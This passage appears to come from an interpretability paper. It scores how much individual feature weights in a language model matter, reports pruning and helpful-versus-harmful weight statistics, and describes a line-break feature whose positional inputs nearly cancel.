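where $p_j$ is the probability the model gives that token. The first two factors resemble a squared Wanda score. The third is close to zero when the token is almost impossible or almost certain. If $s=1$ throughout, a weight of 4 to a token with probability 0.0001 scores 0.0008, while a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.2 scores 0.08, a hundred times more.

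The researchers also measured helpfulness, the average rise in loss when they removed a weight. Size didn't separate helpful weights from harmful ones, because both occurred across the whole range of sizes. It was still a good guide in some cases, such as a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights favoured tokens that do occur in Chinese text. Effectiveness worked better overall. Removing the least effective 70 per cent of weights raised the loss by 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07, far less than removing the same share by size. The most effective weights were all helpful, but the middle range contained both helpful and harmful ones.

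In a random sample, 48 per cent of the weights were helpful on average, 13 per cent had no effect, and the rest were harmful, though many effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The helpful effects added up to about 13 times the harmful ones. Similar numbers of helpful and harmful units can therefore have very unequal total effects, which is another reason to be careful with the even split that Yan and colleagues report.

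The same model contains an example of large contributions that nearly cancel. One feature responds to line breaks in code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Position also reaches the feature through attention. As position changes, these two inputs change by nearly equal and opposite amounts, so their sum stays roughly constant. Removing only one input would disturb the feature, but replacing both with a constant should change little. The weights with the most effect on the feature come from line-break and other whitespace tokens. The line break's weight is small and positive, but the other whitespace tokens have the feature's strongest negative weights, so the feature needs much more input through attention to activate on them.
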